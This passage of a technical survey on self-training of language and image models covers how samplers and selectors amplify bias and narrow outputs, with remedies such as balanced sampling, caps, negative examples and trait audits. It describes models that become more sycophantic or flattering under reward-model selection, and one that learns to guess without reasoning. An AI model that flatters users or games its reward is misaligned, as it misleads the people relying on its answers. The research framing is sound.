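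Guidance had a similar effect in smaller models that Roos and colleagues trained themselves. They trained one on a face dataset in which nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. Its images followed this pattern less often than the training data with weak guidance and few sampling steps, and more often with strong guidance. Roos and colleagues suggest that strong guidance pulls images towards the average of their class, while numerical errors from using few steps let the sampler produce rarer images.

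Two developers could therefore report different levels of bias for the same model. The measured bias also depends on the baseline. Seshadri and others, cited by Roos and colleagues, compared Stable Diffusion's gender ratios with those in its training data. They found that much of the apparent amplification came from comparing short, gender-neutral prompts with the detailed captions used in training, though some remained after they corrected for this.

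In a training loop, the model can learn the skew that the sampler adds. Suppose that without guidance, women appear in 20 percent of a model's pictures of lawyers, and that guidance halves the odds of a woman appearing. If each new model fits the previous model's guided images perfectly and guidance always halves the odds, the share without guidance falls to 11 percent after one round and 3 percent after three, even if nobody selects any images.

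Experiments with generated training data have given less consistent results. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) replaced 20 to 100 percent of about 2.8 million web images with images that Stable Diffusion made from the original captions. They trained OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text, on each version of the dataset and tested it for bias by gender, ethnicity, age and skin tone. They also trained models that write captions. As the share of generated images rose, some biases grew and others shrank, while OpenCLIP's ability to find the right image for a caption stayed about the same.

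Chen and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The original photographs may already have contained the same biases, so the generated images added little bias. Stable Diffusion also drew many faces badly, which may have kept the new models from learning demographic features. If so, generators that draw faces better could increase the bias. The human-written captions may also have limited the effect, because any caption that specified a person's gender largely determined the gender shown in the image.

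*Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (2024) repeatedly added generated images to the training data of image classifiers and also found no uniform trend in bias. The change depended on the dataset, the classifier's architecture and the quality of the generator, among other factors. Its datasets included coloured digits and everyday objects, so the results concern misleading visual cues rather than demographic groups.

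These two studies trained models that interpret images, so they do not directly test a generator that learns from its own highest-scoring pictures. The closest evidence is the CIFAR-10 curation experiment, in which a reward for classifier confidence made the class proportions increasingly unequal. Selecting images by aesthetic score could skew the mix of demographic groups in the same way if images of one group were selected even slightly more often than images of another.

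## Ways to limit narrowing and bias

A developer can limit narrowing and bias when sampling answers, selecting them and training on them, and can check for both before and after each round. Reference data and restarts from the base model limit how far the model moves, but they don't change which answers the selector prefers.

### More attempts on hard prompts

Drawing the same number of samples for every prompt can bias the data heavily towards easy problems. *DART-Math* (2024) examined a set of model-written solutions to the MATH problems and found that it included none for more than half of the hardest problems. The hardest problems supplied only 10.5 percent of the examples. Yet with enough attempts, the models that *DART-Math* tested correctly answered more than 99 percent of a set of MATH test problems. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*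 (2024) reports that hard problems become even rarer in the data as a model trains on its own solutions over several rounds.

The direct remedy is to keep sampling until every prompt has the same number of accepted answers. Getting four takes about 4 samples at a pass rate of 90 percent, 40 at 10 percent and 400 at 1 percent, so nearly all the samples go to the hardest prompts. *DAST* (2025) uses a version that needs less compute, multiplying the number of samples by a larger coefficient for harder questions. Neither approach removes false positives, and more attempts at a multiple-choice problem that the model can't solve mainly produce lucky guesses.

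The model never answers some prompts correctly. For these, *ReGenesis* (2024) gives it the right answer as a hint, as STaR does, but only while it plans its approach. The model then writes the final reasoning without the hint, which makes it harder for the model to work backwards from the answer.

A developer who cares mostly about compute would distribute samples differently. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes Pilot-Commit, a method for GRPO that first draws a small batch of answers to each prompt. It skips prompts with a pass rate above 75 percent, postpones those below 12.5 percent, and uses the remaining samples on the rest. With 64 or 128 samples per prompt, it reached the target accuracy with 1.5 to 1.9 times fewer samples than GRPO. With 16, the reduction ranged from almost nothing to a factor of 1.4. *CERO* (2026) also plans how often to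 return to each prompt over all of training. At equal sampling budgets, it had the highest average mathematics scores on all three models tested.

These methods save compute by focusing on prompts that the model sometimes solves, so they don't protect the hardest ones. A postponed prompt is used only if training on other prompts raises its pass rate.

### Caps and duplicates

Capping the number of examples per prompt, as Singh and colleagues did at ten, takes almost no extra work and stops easy prompts from dominating the training data. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives some theoretical support for covering more prompts instead of sampling each one more often, if every sample takes the same resources. But the measured benefit can be small. *OpenThoughts* (2025) varied the removal of duplicate questions and the number of teacher-model answers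 per question, from 1 to 16. For programming and science, several combinations gave similar results.

Caps also don't balance topics. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* handled this by drawing its prompts from a pool already balanced across the target abilities. Its filter for agreement among answers probably then removed some of the difficult prompts.

Removing near-duplicates prevents rewordings of one solution from filling a prompt's quota, but it is hard to do well. In an example from *An Empirical Study of Data Ability Boundary in LLMs' Math Reasoning* (2024), an automatic filter kept 43 solutions to one problem, only 10 of them distinct. Choosing nine at random gave six distinct solutions, and grouping similar ones before choosing gave seven. The paper suggests that the remaining duplicates had little effect on accuracy.

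Repeating the exact same training examples can cause harm that appears only later. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, used LoRA to train Qwen3.5-9B-Base on its own correct mathematics solutions. One model trained on 579 solutions about eight times each. Another trained on 4,480 solutions once each, and a third trained on the same 579 problems about eight times each, but with a new solution each time. All three then solved about 95 percent of the test problems.

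Sheikh next trained each model's LoRA matrices further on everyday instructions unrelated to mathematics. Accuracy fell from 95.4 to 86.0 percent in the model that had seen repeated solutions but did not fall in the other two. In a harsher test, the model that had seen repeated solutions lost between 12.6 and 61.1 points more than the model that saw each solution once, depending on the run. Mixing 6.25 percent of the original solutions into the later training reduced the accuracy loss by 89 percent in one harsh test and 46 percent in another. Merging the LoRA matrices into the model and starting new ones prevented the loss only in the milder test.

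Fresh solutions are therefore better than repeated ones, but they require more sampling. The on-policy method that Kruszewski and colleagues describe samples them from the updated model. More of its answers are accepted than the original model's were, so fewer samples are wasted.

### Selecting for variety

A selector can also favour correct answers that differ from each other. *Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025) studies fine-tuning on three different solutions to each of 100 problems instead of one solution to each of 300. Because the total stays at 300 solutions, including more solutions per problem means covering fewer problems.

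Another option is to give rare correct answers more weight. In the earlier example, method A supplies 75 percent of the accepted answers and method B 25 percent. Weighting each answer by one over its method's share gives the two methods equal total weight. Weighting by one over the square root of the share is milder, giving A 63 percent of the total weight and B 37 percent.

Rewarding rare answers is risky, since an accepted answer may be rare because its reasoning is wrong. In the pen example, four accepted answers count packs, and one divides eight by two and is right by luck. Weighting the two methods equally would raise the division's share of the training data from 20 to 50 percent. Removing duplicates can have the same effect, since the four sound answers resemble each other. A developer should therefore check an answer's reasoning before rewarding it for being rare.

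How variety is measured also matters, because a score based on wording could miss a loss of syntax. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language -- It Restructures It* (2026) reports that surface markers grow more common during self-training while deeper syntax disappears. *No Model Required* (2026) proposes filtering text by its entropy rate, which measures how unpredictable it is. This requires no access to the model's probabilities, no stronger model and no human data. But unpredictable text can still be wrong, and varied samples can still describe the same method in different words.

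Discarding extreme scores can help preserve variety in image generators. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 by reinforcement learning with PickScore as the reward. At the same average reward, training on images with similar rewards preserved more variety than training on those with widely spread rewards, on all four measures of variety. The method discards some of the best-scoring images, although high scores can also come from the reward model's mistakes. A trait that raises scores slightly across the whole range would still spread.

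### Combining selectors

Two selectors remove more bad answers than one if they make different mistakes. Suppose half of a model's answers are good, and each selector accepts 90 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad. With one selector, 10 percent of the accepted answers are bad. If a second selector's errors are independent and both must accept, only 1.2 percent are bad. But together they also reject 19 percent of the good answers, up from 10 percent with one selector.

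But if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, 6 percent of the accepted answers are bad, and more than half of the benefit of a second selector is lost. A developer can test for this by giving the second selector only the bad answers that the first one accepted. It accepts 10 percent of them if the errors are independent and 55 percent if the correlation is 0.5. If it accepts close to 100 percent, it adds almost nothing.

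A unit test is likely to make different mistakes from a reward model, because it runs the program instead of scoring its text. Combining the two is therefore better than combining two reward models trained on similar preferences. In the experiments by Africa and Mani, selection by an outside reward model usually increased sycophancy, as did most of the methods based on self-agreement, so keeping only outputs that both kinds of selection favored would probably not have removed it.

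Combining selectors also fails when a trait tends to appear in good answers. The keyword "AI", for example, spread under every reward model that Hahm and colleagues tried. In such cases the developer has to find good answers without the trait or filter out answers that contain it, as OpenAI did with creature words. Both methods require someone to have noticed the trait.

### Training on rejected answers

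Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers does little to lower the probability of wrong answers relative to correct ones. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025), this training raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on multiple-choice science questions from 60 to 66 percent, but it did not make the most likely wrong answers much less likely than the right ones. Using rejected answers as negative examples addresses this directly and needs no additional sampling, because the developer has already generated them.

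Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, using eight newly generated answers to each. One version reinforced only right answers, another penalised only wrong ones, and a weighted version did both but gave right answers a tenth of the weight of wrong ones.

| Training, tested on MATH | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@256 |
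|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 |
| Weighted | 76.6 | 90.2 | 96.7 |

Reinforcing only right answers improved first-attempt accuracy but reduced the number of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts. Penalising only wrong answers gave nearly the same first-attempt accuracy without that reduction.

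The toy model from earlier shows how negative examples can preserve variety. It answers correctly by method A 15 percent of the time and by method B 5 percent, and is wrong the other 80 percent. Reinforcing one sample of A changes the scores for A, B and wrong answers in proportion to 0.85, −0.05 and −0.80, which lowers B's score even though B is also correct. Penalising one wrong sample changes them in proportion to 0.15, 0.05 and −0.20, which raises the scores of both methods. Penalising wrong answers therefore raises B's score even in a batch with no sample of B, where reinforcing correct answers would lower it.

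With unlimited fresh samples, both kinds of training would change the scores in the same way on average, because making right answers more likely is the same as making wrong ones less likely. The gap in the table must come from practical details, such as small samples and several updates on each batch. Zhu and colleagues add that training on wrong answers stops by itself once the model no longer makes mistakes on a problem. Training on right answers continues after that point and can keep narrowing the model.

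In later experiments, training on wrong answers alone worked less well. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, compared it with training on right answers alone in three models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved with either, but less than with both together. A Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 got worse with either alone. Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress on wrong answers alone and eventually produced garbled text, while on right answers alone it learned to guess without reasoning. Tang and colleagues attribute the garbled text to penalties that keep moving probability away from likely tokens, so that some of it ends up on irrelevant ones. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, giving right answers half the weight of wrong ones worked best.

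Old samples make negative examples more dangerous, because a fixed dataset keeps pushing a wrong answer down even after the model has stopped giving it. Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), the method that Le Roux and colleagues propose, changes the parameters in the direction

$$\sum_{\text{right}} \nabla \log p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \;-\; \sum_{\text{wrong}} \min\!\left(1, \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}\right)\nabla \log p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)$$

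where the sums run over samples from the old model $p$. Right answers get the ordinary SFT update. A wrong answer starts with a weight of one, and the weight shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. Once the answer is a tenth as likely as it was, its weight is 0.1, so the push fades before it can do much damage.

When an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was trained on grade-school mathematics, penalizing old samples without restraint led it to produce mostly invalid answers. Training on right answers alone was stable but substantially less accurate than TOPR. TOPR also left fewer questions with no correct sample. Accuracy was highest when right answers made up 10 to 20 percent of the effective training weight. Le Roux and colleagues then drew 64 answers per problem, kept only the first right one, and filled the rest of the training set with wrong ones. After several rounds, accuracy reached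 79.6 percent, compared with 75.4 percent for uniform sampling. The method worked less well in early rounds on harder problems, where right answers were too scarce to discard.

Filtering alone achieves most of the improvement in accuracy. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on three mathematics tests, tuning each method separately. The methods included RAFT++, which is RAFT with importance weights and a limit on their size.

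| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT (right answers only) | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ (right answers only) | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Basic policy gradient | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Policy gradient, mixed prompts only | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT achieved 88 percent of GRPO's gain on the Qwen model and 84 percent on the Llama model. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but its answers quickly became less varied. Its progress slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it. The scores in the table measure single-answer accuracy, so they may understate what RAFT++ lost as its answers became less varied.

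On the Llama model, the basic policy gradient did worse than training only on correct answers. Xiong and colleagues traced most of the harm to prompts on which every sample was wrong. From such a prompt, the model can learn which answers to avoid, but it has no correct answer to learn from. Their "mixed prompts only" version discards prompts whose samples are all right or all wrong, which solves this problem but again removes the hardest prompts.

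Penalising a whole answer also penalises its good steps. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,000 wrong answers from a public DeepSeek-R1 dataset, treating them as good examples. The model still improved greatly on AIME 2024 and scored only 5 to 10 percent below one trained on right answers. Changing how rejected answers are used also doesn't correct the selector that rejected them. If a reward model rejects honest answers because they hedge, training against those answers will suppress hedging faster than filtering them out would.

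### Auditing a round

Before training, a developer can measure how often a trait appears in all samples and in the accepted ones. Suppose a model writes 100,000 answers, of which 5,000 praise the user's question, and the selector accepts 40,000 answers, of which 2,800 contain praise. Praise then appears in 5 percent of all answers and 7 percent of accepted ones. The selector accepted 56 percent of the answers with praise and 39 percent of the others, which multiplies the odds of praise by 1.43. If those acceptance rates stay fixed and the model fits its data perfectly, praise will appear in 24 percent of answers after five rounds.

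Labelling 100,000 answers is expensive, so the developer would label a random set from each group. To distinguish rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each set needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

answers. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent of cases in which the rates are equal, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. For 5 and 7 percent, $n$ is about 2,200. With only 200 answers in each set, the developer would detect the difference about 13 percent of the time.

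If 110 of 2,200 samples and 154 of 2,200 accepted samples are labeled as containing praise, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is 0.6 to 3.4 percentage points. Assuming the starting rate is exactly 5 percent, the projected share after five rounds ranges from 9 to 46 percent. The audit shows that the trait will spread but gives only a rough idea of how fast.

The formula assumes independent answers, so the developer should label at most one answer per prompt in each set. With eight answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.3 between them, each set would need about 6,800 answers. Testing 20 traits at once would produce one false alarm on average, and correcting for that raises the requirement to about 4,200 independent answers. The developer should also compare accepted and rejected answers to the same prompts, because a trait may look favoured only because it is common on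 easy prompts.

Even a small share of biased pairs in preference data is worth finding. Hahm and colleagues mixed ordinary preference data with pairs in which only the winning answer contained the keyword. When these pairs made up 5 percent of the data, the keyword spread about as much under best-of-N as it had with the original biased dataset.

Auditing the samples can miss changes that come from the training itself, and these changes seem to explain much of what Africa and Mani observed. They recommend reducing sycophancy before self-agreement training and searching for bad behaviour again afterwards, especially if the model's size has changed.

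The later tests should use the same prompts and sampler settings as the earlier ones. They should include pass@k for a large $k$, because Zhu and colleagues' training on right answers would have looked like a clear success on pass@1 alone. If the model will be fine-tuned further, the developer should repeat the tests afterward, because Sheikh's three models were indistinguishable until that stage.

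Evaluation methods that choose prompts adaptively can save samples but leave some prompts untested. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), one such method reached only 26 percent of the prompts in JailbreakBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, after using as many samples as there were prompts. It needed four times as many samples to reach them all.

An audit finds only the traits that someone thought to measure, and nobody would have thought to measure mentions of goblins before GPT-5.1. A program that compares the frequency of every word in accepted and rejected answers could have flagged them, but it would not detect flattery that uses ordinary words or a faulty argument that reaches the right number.
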